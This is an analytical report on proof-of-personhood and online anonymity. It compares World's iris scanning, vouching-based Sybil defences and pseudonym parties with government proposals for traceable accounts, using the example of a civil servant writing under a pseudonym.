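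| Source of the rate | False matches, one eye | Refused at 18 million, if either eye matches | Refused at 8 billion, if both must match | Repeat enrolments missed, if both must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daugman | 1 in 9 million | 98% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| NEC, a Japanese supplier | 1 in 100 million | 30% | 0.00008% | 9% |
| World's early cautious estimate | 1 in 1 million | Nearly 100% | 0.8% | 1% |

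World's white paper concludes that the system cannot reach billions of people under the either-eye rule and must require both eyes to match before it refuses someone as a duplicate. At Daugman's rate, it would then wrongly refuse about 390,000 people while enrolling 8 billion. However, a cheat would need to spoil the reading of only one eye to enrol again.

Assuming that errors in the two eyes are independent makes the results look better than they are, because bad lighting or a poor camera can affect both eyes at once. An independent test by NIST, the US standards agency, gave less favourable results, which were updated in May 2026. One algorithm searched for both eyes among 500,000 enrolled people. At a setting that wrongly matched 1 in 1,000 people who weren't enrolled, it missed 0.61% of those who were. The same setting would wrongly refuse about 3.5% of new applicants with 18 million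 people enrolled, and nearly all of them with 8 billion.

A stricter threshold would wrongly refuse fewer newcomers, and in the NIST test a tenfold cut in false matches raised missed matches only from 0.51% to 0.61%. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (Daugman, 2005) used 632,500 images from a border-crossing programme and found fewer than one false match in 200 billion at thresholds Daugman considered reasonable. At a rate of one in 200 billion, a newcomer compared with 8 billion people would have a 4% chance of being wrongly refused. World can probably keep both errors low at its present size, but its claim to work for all of humanity rests on its own estimates.

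A wrongly refused person has little evidence to support an appeal, because the system holds no names or documents. Someone with a passport can use another issuer, but a stateless person, for whom the scheme is supposed to matter most, may have no alternative.

### Who has signed up

Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World had roughly 18 million users in April 2026, about 1.1 million of them in North America. The total is about 0.2% of the world's population. In a job notice, Tools for Humanity reports users in 160 countries. World made its ID app available in more than 150 countries in October, but its "proof of human" still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

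The company has moved from giving away its own cryptocurrency to selling personhood checks to other businesses. In April 2026 Tinder extended a Japanese pilot to the United States, letting users show that a real person was behind a profile. Zoom agreed to use World ID against deepfakes on video calls, and World also offers checks for AI agents. Each business decides whether to ask for a selfie, a government ID or an Orb scan.

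The Zoom product went on general sale to business customers on 18 October. According to Torpey, its first partners included the investment firms Bain Capital and Pantera. Pantera and Bain's crypto arm had both bought World's token, so the firms' interest is weak evidence of wider demand. These deals also do not test what the civil servant needs. A Zoom badge appears beside a face that colleagues usually know, whereas she wants to argue with strangers for years under an invented name.

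### The regulators' orders

World's token created its biggest legal problem. Within a week of launching in Kenya, World had registered more than 350,000 people, about a quarter of its users worldwide, and given each of them tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, according to *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society group, took the project to court.

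On 5 May 2025 the High Court ruled for the Katiba Institute. Justice Roselyne Aburili found that World's companies had not done the data protection impact assessment that Kenyan law requires, and that consent obtained with cryptocurrency was invalid. She barred them from collecting more data without an assessment or with such inducements, and quashed earlier approvals. Michalsons, a law firm, reported that she gave the companies seven days to delete the data under the Data Protection Commissioner's supervision. The institute has since welcomed the deletion.

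The Philippines' National Privacy Commission reached a similar view in October 2025. It ordered World to stop because the tokens amounted to "undue influence", which made users' consent invalid.

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD) ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024, after ten covert visits to six sites. World had scanned 8,302 people in Hong Kong. The PCPD (2024) found that the face and iris images were unnecessary and excessive for the purpose, and that the collection was unfair, in part because the privacy notice and consent form were not available in Chinese. World could keep data for up to ten years to train its AI models, which the commissioner considered too long, according to The Block's *Hong Kong orders Worldcoin to cease local operations*.

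In March 2024, Spain blocked the World project and Portugal told it to stop collecting data. Indonesia suspended it in May 2025. In April 2026, Biometric Update listed Germany, Brazil and South Korea among the places with bans or enforcement action. It also reported that Thai authorities had drawn World into a money-laundering investigation around the start of that year.

In response to the Hong Kong order, the Worldcoin Foundation told Blockhead (2024) that it operated lawfully. More broadly, it argues that it holds no biometric data. World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that people understand "you don't have to give Sam or any of us your photo", and that everything is open source and auditable (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*).

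The changes of spring 2024 address some of Hong Kong's complaints. The commissioner's staff had made their visits by January, before World stopped storing images and split up the iris codes. The changes do not address the objection in Kenya and the Philippines to paying people for consent. World could drop the payments, but they helped attract users, and a verified speaker needs many other enrolled users to remain anonymous.

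### What a dissident risks

World's design protects the civil servant well against the forum and reasonably well against World. Her risks come mostly from her own government and begin when she enrols.

Going to an Orb is a visible act in a known place. Fortune (2025) reported that Orbs in Britain would be placed in shopping malls and on high streets, and later in shops, where people could use them like cash machines. Researchers at INSS, part of the US National Defense University, recommend continuous monitoring of Orb locations for security reasons. A hostile government could use the same monitoring to list visitors without having to break any cryptography. The danger falls as more people enrol for ordinary reasons, such as dating or concert tickets, and is greatest where few people have enrolled. If a government knew that a user lived in Hong Kong and had enrolled there, the user's anonymity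 set would be at most 8,302 people.

Enrolling early would help, since a visit two years before her first post would draw less attention than one the week after the forum changed its rules. Her phone would still be a danger. Personal Custody protects her from the company by keeping the photographs, the iris code and the credential on her phone, so police who force her to unlock it get all of them and can use them to find her posts.

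A leak from the operators would expose less, but for longer, because she can change a password or cancel a passport but cannot change her irises. If two operators colluded, or an attacker broke into both, a government with its own iris records could search for her among the enrolled for the rest of her life. Bloemen and colleagues warn that holders of such a database could use it to discriminate against particular ethnicities, and point to Human Rights Watch's work on biometric systems that endangered Afghans. World's critics have long made a broader objection. Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence, accused the project of "cataloguing eyeballs" and advised against using biometrics for anything.

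The regulators' orders also weaken the claim that biometric enrolment doesn't depend on the state. Several governments have shut every Orb in their country to protect citizens' data, and a government that wanted to silence its critics could do the same. People who had already enrolled would keep their credentials, but everyone else would have to enrol abroad, and most of them would need a passport to do so.

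## The case for vouching and many overlapping identities

Passport schemes and World rely on different evidence, but both aim to give each person one credential. Supporters of plural identity think this one-per-person rule is the danger, whatever the evidence. They would let people hold several identities, supported by different kinds of proof, and make each extra one harder to get than the last. Many also want people to vouch for one another, so that nobody needs a state or a company to confirm that they exist. Official ID is a problem for an estimated 1.1 billion people, according to *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a 2020 review of such schemes by Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues.

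### Why one identity is too few

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made the argument in a June 2025 essay. He agreed that zero-knowledge proofs can keep names away from services, but he worried about how the one-per-person rule affects people who write under pseudonyms, even when the cryptography works perfectly.

Such people need one account under their own name for colleagues and relatives, and another for things they would not say in front of them. If each person can have only one account, most will keep the one under their own name. Suppose the civil servant also uses the forum under her own name, to ask about home repairs. Once the check begins, she can verify only one of her accounts. If she picks the named one, her pseudonym loses its standing even though nobody has traced it.

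The rule also makes coercion easier, because anyone who gets the one secret on her phone can find everything she has written. Governments ask for this kind of access. In June 2025 the United States began telling student visa applicants to set their social media profiles to public.

Raising the limit on accounts per credential helps only a little. If a site allows three, an option that Adler and colleagues describe, an official who has seen two of a user's accounts knows to demand the third. Without a fixed limit, the official cannot be sure that the user has handed over every account, and the user can plausibly deny having more.

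### What a thousand identities should cost

Free and unlimited identities would bring back the Sybil attack, so Buterin proposed that holding N identities should ideally cost about N². If one identity cost $1, the civil servant could keep three pseudonyms for $9, while a troll farm would pay $1 million for a thousand. The Nth identity would add 2N − 1 dollars to the total, so the tenth would cost $19 and the thousandth $1,999.

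IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, cites Buterin's rule in its design for private identity. But the design sets a flat deposit of 0.1 ether (Ethereum's currency) per identity, so the total deposit rises in proportion to the number of identities.

| Identities held | Flat deposit of 0.1 ether each | N² price, starting at 0.1 ether |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

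The flat deposit is also refundable, so an attacker gives up only the use of the money while the fake accounts are running.

The N² price has weaknesses too, since an attacker can split the identities among accomplices. If M people each hold an equal share of N identities, the total cost falls to N²/M. Split among 100 people, a thousand identities cost 10,000 units instead of a million.

A harder problem is that, to charge someone more for a tenth identity, the system has to establish that they already hold nine. A zero-knowledge proof could establish this privately, but only if an issuer had first made sure that the person enrolled just once. The scheme would then depend on a one-per-person register again.

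Buterin treated N² as an ideal and looked for ways to approximate it without exact accounting. He favoured plural identity, in which services accept many kinds of proof and none is dominant. In its explicit form, members of a person's community vouch for that person's identity, and others vouch for those members in turn. The implicit form resembles today's web, where someone can sign in with a Google account, a phone number or a government ID, and most services accept more than one. Under either form, a second identity takes some effort and a hundredth takes far more, because each person has a limited number of friends and documents to use.

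Buterin warned that plural identity can disappear without anyone abolishing it. If one form of ID gets close to full market share, services can demand it from everybody and bring back the one-per-person rule. Even a private, audited, open-source credential would leave the civil servant with one account if everyone held it.

### How a web of vouches exposes fakes

Explicit plural identity needs a way to tell a community of real people from a group of fake accounts. A trust map has a dot for every account and a line between any two whose owners trust each other. An attacker can draw any number of lines among their own fake accounts, but a line to a real person requires that person's agreement. A large group of fakes therefore tends to form a dense cluster with only a few lines to everyone else.

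*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) turned this into a test that members can run without a central authority. Each account traces a long route through the map, from friend to friend. Everyone along the way follows a fixed rule, so a route arriving from a given friend always leaves by the same other friend. A member accepts a newcomer only if their two routes cross and the newcomer has registered at the crossing point.

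Routes from two honest people nearly always cross, for the same reason that in a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. In a network of a million people, each route needs to visit only somewhat more than a thousand people at random. Routes from fake accounts can reach honest people only through the few lines out of the cluster. Because of the fixed rule, all routes that use the same line follow the same path afterwards and differ only in how many steps they have left. One line therefore carries no more distinct routes than a route has steps, and each route can register only one account.

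In a simulated network of a million people, this method let in nearly 2,000 fakes per line, so an attacker trusted by 500 people could get about as many fake accounts accepted as there were real ones. Above about 15,000 lines, the method set no limit. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues replaced each long route with many short ones, which cut the number to about 10 fakes per line for up to roughly 100,000 lines. They also proved that no method of this kind can reduce the number to zero.

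These limits assume that a network is "fast mixing", meaning that someone who wanders at random from friend to friend could soon be almost anywhere in it. Yu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough in data from two social networks, Friendster and LiveJournal, and a database of computer science papers. A small, closed community with few outside ties could still look like a cluster of fakes.

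The limits also matter only if lines to real people are hard to get. Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, points out in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) that people accept friend requests from strangers and often follow back anyone who follows them. Ford adds that an attacker can give each fake a few lines to real people and none to the other fakes, which leaves no cluster to find. This costs more per account, but a well-funded attacker can pay people or use AI to make the friends. Researchers have found many fake accounts with this pattern on a real social network.

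Friends can't easily vouch for uniqueness either. They can confirm that the civil servant is a real person because they have met her, but not that she has no other account, since people routinely hide parts of their lives from those closest to them. Ford thinks it would be wrong to ask friends to confirm this, because it would turn them into informants. Being unable to rule out other accounts is a serious flaw in a strict one-per-person system, but it is partly an advantage for Buterin's purposes because it leaves room for a second pseudonym.

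### Limiting how many people each member can admit

A network can also limit the vouches members can give, without anyone having to study the map. Duniter, the software behind a community currency called Ğ1, admits people who have collected enough vouches from members. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) proves an upper limit on how many fake identities attackers can create there.

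Suppose a newcomer needs five vouches and each member can give ten. Fakes in the same layer can give each other four of the five, so each needs only one from outside its layer and has six left to pass on to the next. For each spare vouch the attackers hold, they can create at most 1 fake one step away, 6 more at two steps and 36 at three, or 43 in all. The number of new fakes grows sixfold with every step, so the cap on vouches does little to limit them unless the network also limits how many steps away a newcomer may be.

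IPTF specifies a stricter rule, which it has not yet built. A newcomer would need three vouches and could only ever give two. Every admission would therefore use up more vouches than it created, so an attacker with 100 fakes could add at most 200 more. The same limit would apply to honest members, so a network with 1,000 founders could only ever admit fewer than 2,000 other people. Duniter's looser rule lets a movement keep growing, but it also lets the number of fakes grow.

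### The systems people use

Circles is a currency in which each member creates their own coins, one an hour. Anyone can open an account, but according to Gnosis' *Circles V2*, coins travel only along links of trust, so a fake account that nobody trusts produces coins that nobody will take. Gnosis (2026), the company that supports Circles, estimated that it had 25,391 registered people at the end of June 2026, up from 15,616 three months earlier. Of these, 8,859 were regularly creating coins. Gnosis nevertheless judged that its Circles-based app was growing too slowly for a consumer product. It cut the app's team and said the app would leave the company in the following quarter.

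BrightID is closer to the academic designs. Members connect with people they know, and software analyses the resulting graph. Some also had to appear on a video call, listen and respond. In January 2026 Human Passport stopped accepting BrightID as one of its proofs, citing "low activity and verification issues" (*Stamp Re-weight*, 2026). It also dropped Idena, a network whose members solved puzzles at set times, which had largely collapsed into pools of paid accounts.

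Proof of Humanity, a project of the dispute-resolution cooperative Kleros, asks for a name, a photo and a short video, and lets other people challenge the entry. Kleros' *Proof of Humanity* reports almost 19,000 registrations for the first version, launched in 2021. High fees and a split in the community led Kleros to rebuild it on a cheaper blockchain. Kleros acknowledges that entries are not anonymous. According to Kleros (2026), its developers finished a first version of software in 2025 that would let registered people prove membership in zero knowledge. That would keep the civil servant's posts from being linked to her entry, but her name and face would still be on a public list.

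Human Passport is much larger and mixes many kinds of evidence. Biometric Update's *Holonym acquires Gitcoin Passport in proof-of-personhood expansion* reported that the Holonym Foundation bought it for $10 million. Users collect "stamps" worth points, and each service sets its own passing score. Since January 2026, accounts with the games shop Steam and the chat service Discord have been worth 2.8 points each, a biometric check 6, and a check called Proof of Clean Hands 3. Someone with all four has 14.6 points, but a funding round that spring required either 15 points or a high enough score from software that judges the user's past transactions.

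By June 2026, 2.18 million accounts had completed at least one check. The Holonym Foundation (2026) says this is not the number that would pass a service's threshold.

Human Passport accepts many proofs at once, but its scoring works against people with several pseudonyms. To reach a threshold, the civil servant has to link her gaming account, her chat account and perhaps her passport to one digital wallet. A second pseudonym would need a second set of proofs. When Human Passport still accepted BrightID, a user who had claimed that stamp for one wallet had to wait 90 days before using it for another, according to Human Passport's *BrightID Stamp (Retired)*. This makes extra identities harder to get, roughly as Buterin wanted, though an attacker who buys accounts in bulk can get them more easily than an honest person who has to use their own.

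Systems based mainly on vouching are still tiny next to World, which has 18 million users. Buterin recognised that they struggle to grow. He suggested that one-per-person projects could merge with them by supplying the first large group of verified people, who could then vouch for others. The web of vouches would at first depend on the kind of register he wants to avoid, but less so as people joined through friends.

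### One body in one place

Ford proposes a pseudonym party, which requires neither documents nor friends to vouch for people. Everyone gathers at the same time, and each person leaves with one anonymous token. This works because a person can be in only one place at a time.

People enter a closed-off space before a deadline, when the organisers shut the entrances. Attendees leave one at a time, and an organiser scans one code from each. The organisers publish the list of codes, and anyone who watched or filmed the event can compare its length with the number of people present. The codes are random numbers, so the list contains no names. Each code works until the next event, which might be a week or a year later.

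Many towns can take part if they all shut their doors at the same moment. Noon in one place is the middle of the night in another, so Ford suggests varying the hour or dividing the world into about three regions. With regions, a few people near the borders could collect two tokens. Dishonest organisers could also use AI to fake a video of an event that never happened. To guard against this, volunteers chosen by lottery would secretly attend parties in other towns, counting the people there and filming while appearing to be ordinary attendees.

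Like a personhood credential, a token produces a different code at each service, but Ford would not use it to limit how many accounts a person can open. A site would count a "like" only if it came with a valid token, and would count each token once per post. The civil servant could keep both her named account and her pseudonym, and the minister's supporters could not make a post look popular with a thousand fake accounts. They could still fill the forum with posts, but the ranking would do little to promote them.

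The design also tries to protect people from coercion. Before leaving, each attendee hands over any recording device and enters a curtained booth, where a machine prints one real token and several fakes. Only the attendee learns which is which, and nothing on the paper proves it afterwards. Someone who has taken a bribe, or whose husband demands the token, can hand over a fake and keep the real one. If carrying the real token out is too dangerous, the attendee can use it in the booth to delegate their vote to someone they trust. Ford described the machine as a work in progress.

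Fake tokens protect votes much better than they protect speech. A coercer who casts a vote with a fake token cannot tell that the vote doesn't count. If a forum required a token to open an account, the coercer could test the token by trying to sign up. Under Ford's own plan, tokens affect only the counting of likes, so the forum would have to hide which likes counted.

Attendance takes time and travel, and people who are ill, on shift or caring for someone may miss the party and lose their standing until the next one. Ford suggests that absent workers could agree to location tracking during the event to prove that they were not collecting a token elsewhere. He accepts that prisoners and people in authoritarian surveillance states may be unable to attend at all.

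The party also exposes the people who attend. The count is trustworthy because many people film it, but the same footage shows who was there. Ford would allow masks and costumes, but the mobile network could still locate attendees' phones. A government could also ban the masks or the gathering. The danger is smaller if the party doubles as a concert that thousands of people would attend anyway.

### A record of who trusts whom

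Vouching saves people from having to travel, but it leaves a more revealing record. A list of who vouched for whom shows who trusts whom, which is what a security service wants to learn about a protest movement. If the police identify one member, they can use the list to find others.

The designers of the early schemes wanted to protect networks against fakes and did not try to hide the links between people. Yu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the whole graph, and showed that their limits on fakes still held. *Preserving Link Privacy in Social Network Based Systems* (2012) found that an adversary could learn people's trust relationships from every graph-based defence it reviewed.

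The same concern applies to BrightID. White (2022), a critic of the crypto industry, objected in *Is "acceptably non-dystopian" self-sovereign identity even possible?* that BrightID revealed a huge web of who had verified whom and how well they said they knew each other. White also noted that a person's bad standing could count against their connections. If the authorities got a dissident flagged as a fake, her friends would have a reason to cut their links to her.

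BrightID replies that names and photos pass only between the two people who connect, and that its graph records no personally identifying information. But removing names from a graph doesn't make it anonymous. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed this in 2009 by comparing a Twitter graph without names to a separate graph from the photo site Flickr. They started from a few people they could match in both graphs, then compared those people's contacts and worked outwards. Using only the pattern of links, they re-identified a third of the people who had accounts on both sites, with an error rate of 12%. A government with phone records would have a better reference graph than Flickr's.

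Several methods could hide the links, each at some cost:

- **Altering the graph.** *Preserving Link Privacy in Social Network Based Systems* replaces some real links with false ones before anyone analyses the graph. In its tests SybilLimit accepted a larger share of honest people on the altered graphs than on the originals. The changes can also affect how many fakes get in, because they alter the number of lines between fakes and honest people.
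- **Analysing an encrypted graph.** Software can in principle search for clusters without decrypting the links, but Ford judged this far too slow for large networks in 2020. Nobody could inspect the graph to find out why the software had rejected a real person, which would make appeals difficult.
- **Proving vouches in zero knowledge.** Under the IPTF design, a newcomer would collect three vouches privately and combine them into one proof that shows there are three without showing whose they are. No graph would appear on the public blockchain. Without a graph nobody can look for clusters, so the design has to rely on rationing vouches.

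Hiding the vouches would protect the civil servant from anyone reading the public record, but the three people who vouched for her would still know they had done so. They would not need to know her pseudonym, and if she had enrolled early, their knowledge would reveal little, as with a visit to an Orb. If she used several pseudonyms, software that matches writing styles might connect them without using the graph.

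Cryptography cannot help people who have nobody to vouch for them, such as a migrant who has just arrived or someone who has cut ties with a violent family. Ford notes that graph analysis can reject real people because they have few connections. Supporters of plural identity reply that such people could use a different proof, such as a passport, an iris scan or a deposit, but of these a refugee with no papers or savings would have only the iris scan.

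## The case for accounts that the authorities can trace

Anonymous credentials, iris scans and vouching are all meant to keep a speaker's legal name hidden, which is a problem for anyone the speaker harms. Suppose a member of the forum, writing under an invented name, falsely accuses a local doctor of abusing patients. The forum can ban the author, and with a personhood credential it can keep him from returning, but the doctor has nobody to sue. Supporters of traceable accounts want every account tied to a known person, so that a court or the police could find the author. Most would let him keep the invented name in public.

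### Real names or traceable pseudonyms

Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, goes further and wants users' names to be public. "I want to see real names on the internet," he said in February 2026, according to Democracy Without Borders' *It's the end of internet anonymity as we know it*. *German chancellor echoes the frequent — and illiberal — call to end online anonymity* (2026) reports that he compared internet users with politicians, who argue under their own names.

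Greece's digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, complained in April 2026 that anonymous users can destroy a person's reputation "without facing any consequences". He cited the citizens of ancient Greece as a model because they gave their opinions "openly and by name". But his government would let people keep pseudonyms if each account is tied to a verifiable identity, according to The Online Citizen's *Greece advances plan to link social media accounts to real identities*.

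At Davos in January 2025, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, proposed requiring platforms across the EU to tie every account to the EU's digital identity wallet, so that the authorities could identify the person behind a nickname after a crime. He compared an unlinked profile to a car without a licence plate.

Turkey's justice minister, Akın Gürlek, wants to require everyone to give a national ID number to use social media, and wants platforms to remove accounts that have none. He said that people who insult others online "must bear the consequences", Democracy Without Borders reports.

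Under Merz's rule, the civil servant's colleagues would learn who she is as soon as she posted. Under the other three, she would have a traceable pseudonym. She writes about a minister, so it matters a great deal whether his government could look up her identity.

### What a name behind the account would add

Victims of online abuse in Germany can already ask a court to make a platform disclose the data it holds on the person responsible, but platforms often hold very little. According to HateAid (2023), a German group that supports these victims, the IP address of a user's connection is far more useful to them than the pseudonym or email address the user gave the platform. But a court in Schleswig ruled in 2022 that the disclosure law did not cover IP addresses, so a victim could win the case and receive only a throwaway email address.

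The German judges' association (Deutscher Richterbund) has asked for a right to disclosure that works in practice and helps victims of digital violence learn who the offender is. The request appears in its July 2026 entry in parliament's lobbying register, *Stärkung des zivilrechtlichen und strafrechtlichen Schutzes vor digitaler Gewalt*.

Supporters also expect people to be more careful when they can be traced. The speaker in a speech published by the German state government of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern argued that offenders feel fairly safe online because tracing them takes the police so much effort. This may be true of people who make threats without knowing how easily the law could reach them. It is less clear that identification improves debate in general, and the usual test case is South Korea's experiment with identity checks on large sites.

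AI adds a newer reason to make accounts traceable. Some politicians, including Markus Söder, the premier of Bavaria, regard real names as the only weapon against troll factories and AI-driven disinformation, according to heise online's *Demolition ball for freedom of speech*. A personhood credential limits how many accounts one operator can run but hides who the operator is. If every account had a recorded owner, investigators could find out who was behind the agents praising the minister. Honest operators could run agents openly, because somebody would be accountable for what the agents posted.

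In *The Anonymous Internet*, a draft paper from Yale Law School, Bryan Choi argues that limiting anonymity would protect other freedoms. He does not claim that it would prevent abuse or improve security. Choi thinks the internet is valuable mainly because ordinary users can put it to uses that nobody planned, a quality the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls generativity. The same openness lets people do harm, and anonymity lets them do it with impunity, so a state that insists on curbing the harm has to restrict either openness or anonymity. Limits on anonymity discourage certain people from certain acts, while removing a capability takes it away from everybody. On this reasoning, a forum that cannot find its abusers will end up closing features to all its members, or shutting down altogether, as Digg did partly because of bots.

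Choi's argument depends on there being only two things to restrict. A one-per-person credential now offers a third option for spam and repeat offenders, because it lets a forum limit accounts and enforce bans without learning any names. His choice between the two still applies to defamation and threats, since a ban does not compensate a defamed doctor. Choi also concedes that identification achieves little across borders or against petty offences too numerous to prosecute.

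### Who holds the link

Choi compares anonymity to a curtain with a few people behind it who know the speaker's name. The speaker's safety depends on how many people know the name and how firmly law, custom or money binds them to silence. Designs for traceable accounts differ mainly in who those people are.

**The platform keeps the names.** The forum, or a company it hires, checks the civil servant's ID and records her name beside her account. The police or a court can then order the forum to hand over the entry. According to netzpolitik.org's *Schlagwort: Identifizierungspflicht*, an interior minister of the German state of Lower Saxony proposed roughly this some years ago for large gaming platforms and social networks, whose users would give their names and addresses. This approach needs no new technology, but it leaves every site with a file of names that its staff can read and hackers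 can steal.

The law can also compel the forum to reveal who its users are. Democracy Without Borders cites a *Washington Post* investigation into how the US Department of Homeland Security used administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval, to demand details of people who had criticised the government. One of them had only sent an email about the deportation of an Afghan asylum seeker.

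*'Social media license plates', because safety must come before privacy!* (Huiskes, 2025), an individual contributor's post on an EU discussion site, describes a system in which the state keeps the record linking accounts to people. A user would prove her identity once to a government body, which would give her a code, the "plate", for her account. The forum would see the plate but not her name. Only law enforcement could connect a plate to a person, or two plates to each other. She could have as many plates as she liked, including for AI bots, provided she registered them all.

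This protects her from the forum much better than the first design does. But the register would list all her accounts on every site, and the police could consult it without the forum knowing. This design would also do little about fake majorities, because a troll farm could register a thousand accounts in one person's name and the forum could not tell that they were linked.

Two bodies can each hold half of the information needed to identify an account holder. Suppose the civil servant's ID number is 4821. Her phone picks a random number, 7350, and sends it to a court registry. It adds the two numbers to get 12,171, keeps the last four digits, and sends 2171 to the forum. Both halves carry the same account label. As with World's iris codes, neither half reveals anything by itself. When a judge orders disclosure, the registry gets 2171 from the forum, subtracts 7350 and adds 10,000 to get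 4821.

Her phone would also have to prove that the halves add up to the number on a genuine ID, since otherwise she could send made-up numbers. It could do this with a zero-knowledge proof like the one Alice's phone produced. Cryptographers have studied more elaborate versions since the 1990s under the names group signatures and identity escrow. The Greek government has not said which design it prefers, and Papastergiou says only that there are "many technical ways".

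Germany is moving towards a rough version of the split table without checking anyone's ID. A platform can log the IP address an account posted from at 21:04, and the internet provider can log which customer had that address at the time. A bill to make providers store this data went from the cabinet to parliament last spring, according to the detectives' union, BDK (2026). Together the logs can be used to trace the person who pays for the connection, who may not be the person who posted. They don't help if the author used Tor, and HateAid accepts that no such data can guarantee an identification. The civil servant can therefore still protect herself by taking care, which she could not do if she had to show ID to open an account.

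| Where the link sits | Who can name the speaker | What a thief gets | What the doctor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the platform | Its staff, and anyone who can compel it | Names beside accounts, for one site | A name |
| With the state | The state, without asking the platform | Names beside accounts, for every site | A name |
| Split between two bodies | Both acting together | Random digits, unless they rob both | A name, if both cooperate |
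| Nowhere (unlinkable credential) | Only someone with the speaker's phone | Account codes without names | The author's ban from the forum |

In the first three rows, a record of the speaker's name exists, and the law determines who may see it. An unlinkable credential leaves no such record, so the issuer and the forum cannot produce one even when a court has good reason to order it.

### What has become law

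China's Cybersecurity Law has made accounts traceable since 2017 by requiring platforms to obtain a user's real identity before letting them post, although users may show a nickname. Two government bodies proposed a national identity service in 2024, and its final rules took effect on 15 July 2025. Someone who registers with an ID document receives a "network number", a string of letters and digits that stands for one person and contains no name. The rules make the service voluntary for users and encourage platforms to accept it. Platforms that accept it may not also demand a user's name and ID number unless a law requires them or the user agrees.

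The Chinese service thus moves the link from the first row of the table towards the second. Users give each company less personal information, so a leak at one company exposes less. But the police ministry, which leads the service, could see where people use their numbers.

None of the four politicians' proposals had got that far at the last report.

| Proposal | Latest known position |
|---|---|
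| Turkey: national ID number for every account | In spring 2026 the government said it was sending a bill to parliament |
| Greece: verified identity behind every account | Government plan, without a timetable in April 2026 |
| Spain: accounts tied to the EU wallet | A call for EU action in January 2025; the wallet was still voluntary by law in February 2026 |
| Germany: real names on display | The chancellor's demand, which his justice minister opposes |

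Gürlek also said that platforms had agreed to the Turkish terms, though not which platforms.

Greece has since passed or prepared narrower measures. In June 2026 the prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, told his cabinet that it should consider how "we too, as politicians" could be protected from anonymous abuse, according to *Μητσοτάκης* (news.makedonias.gr, 2026). In October parliament barred children under 15 from social media from 1 January 2027 (Venizelos, *«Μπλόκο» για τους ανηλίκους στα social media*, 2026). A justice ministry bill that had yet to go before the cabinet in mid-November would help prosecutors investigate online crime and impose heavy fines on large platforms, according to *Έρχεται νομοσχέδιο που προβλέπει αυστηρά πρόστιμα σε μεγάλες πλατφόρμες* (Kandyli, 2026). National elections are due early in 2027, and officials have suggested that an EU rule might work better than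 a Greek one.

In Germany, Merz's coalition partners, the Social Democrats, would rather let people use the EU wallet from 2027 to show that they are real people. The government's own bill targets individual offenders. The cabinet adopted it on 7 October 2026 (Bundesregierung, *Kabinett beschließt besseren Schutz vor digitaler Gewalt*, 2026). Platforms would have to release names faster, and judges could order them to block accounts (heise online, *Gesetz gegen „digitale Gewalt“*, 2026). Late changes added an offence covering fake accounts and a right to have criminal content deleted (Köver, *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden*, 2026).

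The Australian state of Victoria announced a similar approach in July 2026. A tribunal could order platforms to identify anonymous accounts accused of vilification, according to *Victoria proposes forcing social media platforms to unmask anonymous accounts* (Stan, 2026). The opposition doubted that the law would pass before the November state election, according to *Victoria unveils new powers to unmask anonymous social media accounts* (The News International, 2026).

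### Would court orders be enough?

Critics of universal identification say that courts can already unmask offenders in many cases, and that better enforcement would help more than a new register. heise online cites a 2021 analysis of Twitter in which 99% of the people who wrote hate messages were already identifiable, and a Swiss study in which 5% of users wrote 78% of the hateful comments. If both findings hold generally, the main obstacle is a shortage of police and prosecutors. However, "identifiable" is a looser standard than a verified name, and the doctor's problem is the author who can't be identified.

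The German government expects the bill to lead to 3,810 extra proceedings a year, according to Dobler (2026), in *Digitale Gewalt*. Even if every one were a request for a name, that would be about one for every 22,000 residents, while a rule like Greece's would record the identity of everybody who posts. This suggests that recording everyone's identity would serve to identify only a few people. Supporters can reply that the number is low because victims have given up on cases they expect to lose, and some surely have.

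Other remedies, such as court-ordered blocks, don't require the offender's name. The civil-rights group GFF wants courts to be able to act even when the offender is unknown or can't be reached. In *Gesetz gegen digitale Gewalt* (2024), the digital-policy association D64 also welcomes court-ordered blocks, but it would limit disclosure to crimes because it believes a wider rule would endanger journalists and activists. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a research institute, thinks that disclosure and blocks together address real gaps in enforcement, according to its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes gegen digitale Gewalt*.

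Today a blocked user can open another account in a minute, but a personhood credential would make the block last. Blocking and the credential together would give the doctor much of what he needs without a register of names, though they would not get him damages. They also would not help someone who has received a credible death threat, which is the strongest case for being able to find the author.

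### The record itself

A record of names can leak, officials can misuse it, and it may silence people who have done nothing wrong. Bernd Eckenfels, commenting on the licence-plate proposal, thought that the chilling effect of a central register would harm society more than the abuse it prevented, even if people kept their pseudonyms. In June 2026, a speaker in Austria's parliament objected that a real-name rule would put every user under suspicion and deprive women who have suffered violence of anonymous places to seek help (Nationalrat, 2026).

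Huiskes replied to Eckenfels that privacy on social media is already gone, since advertisers can recognise people by their IP addresses and browsers, and asked whether he drove without a licence plate. The first point is fair for people who take no precautions, but the civil servant can use Tor to hide from advertisers, and she could not hide from a register she had to join before speaking. The comparison with cars is weaker still, because a plate identifies a vehicle after an accident, whereas an equivalent for accounts would link people to everything they had written, most of it lawful.

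Splitting the table between two bodies answers part of the objection. It protects against thieves and curious staff, but not against a change in the law, since a parliament that can require the split can also require the two bodies to recombine the table.

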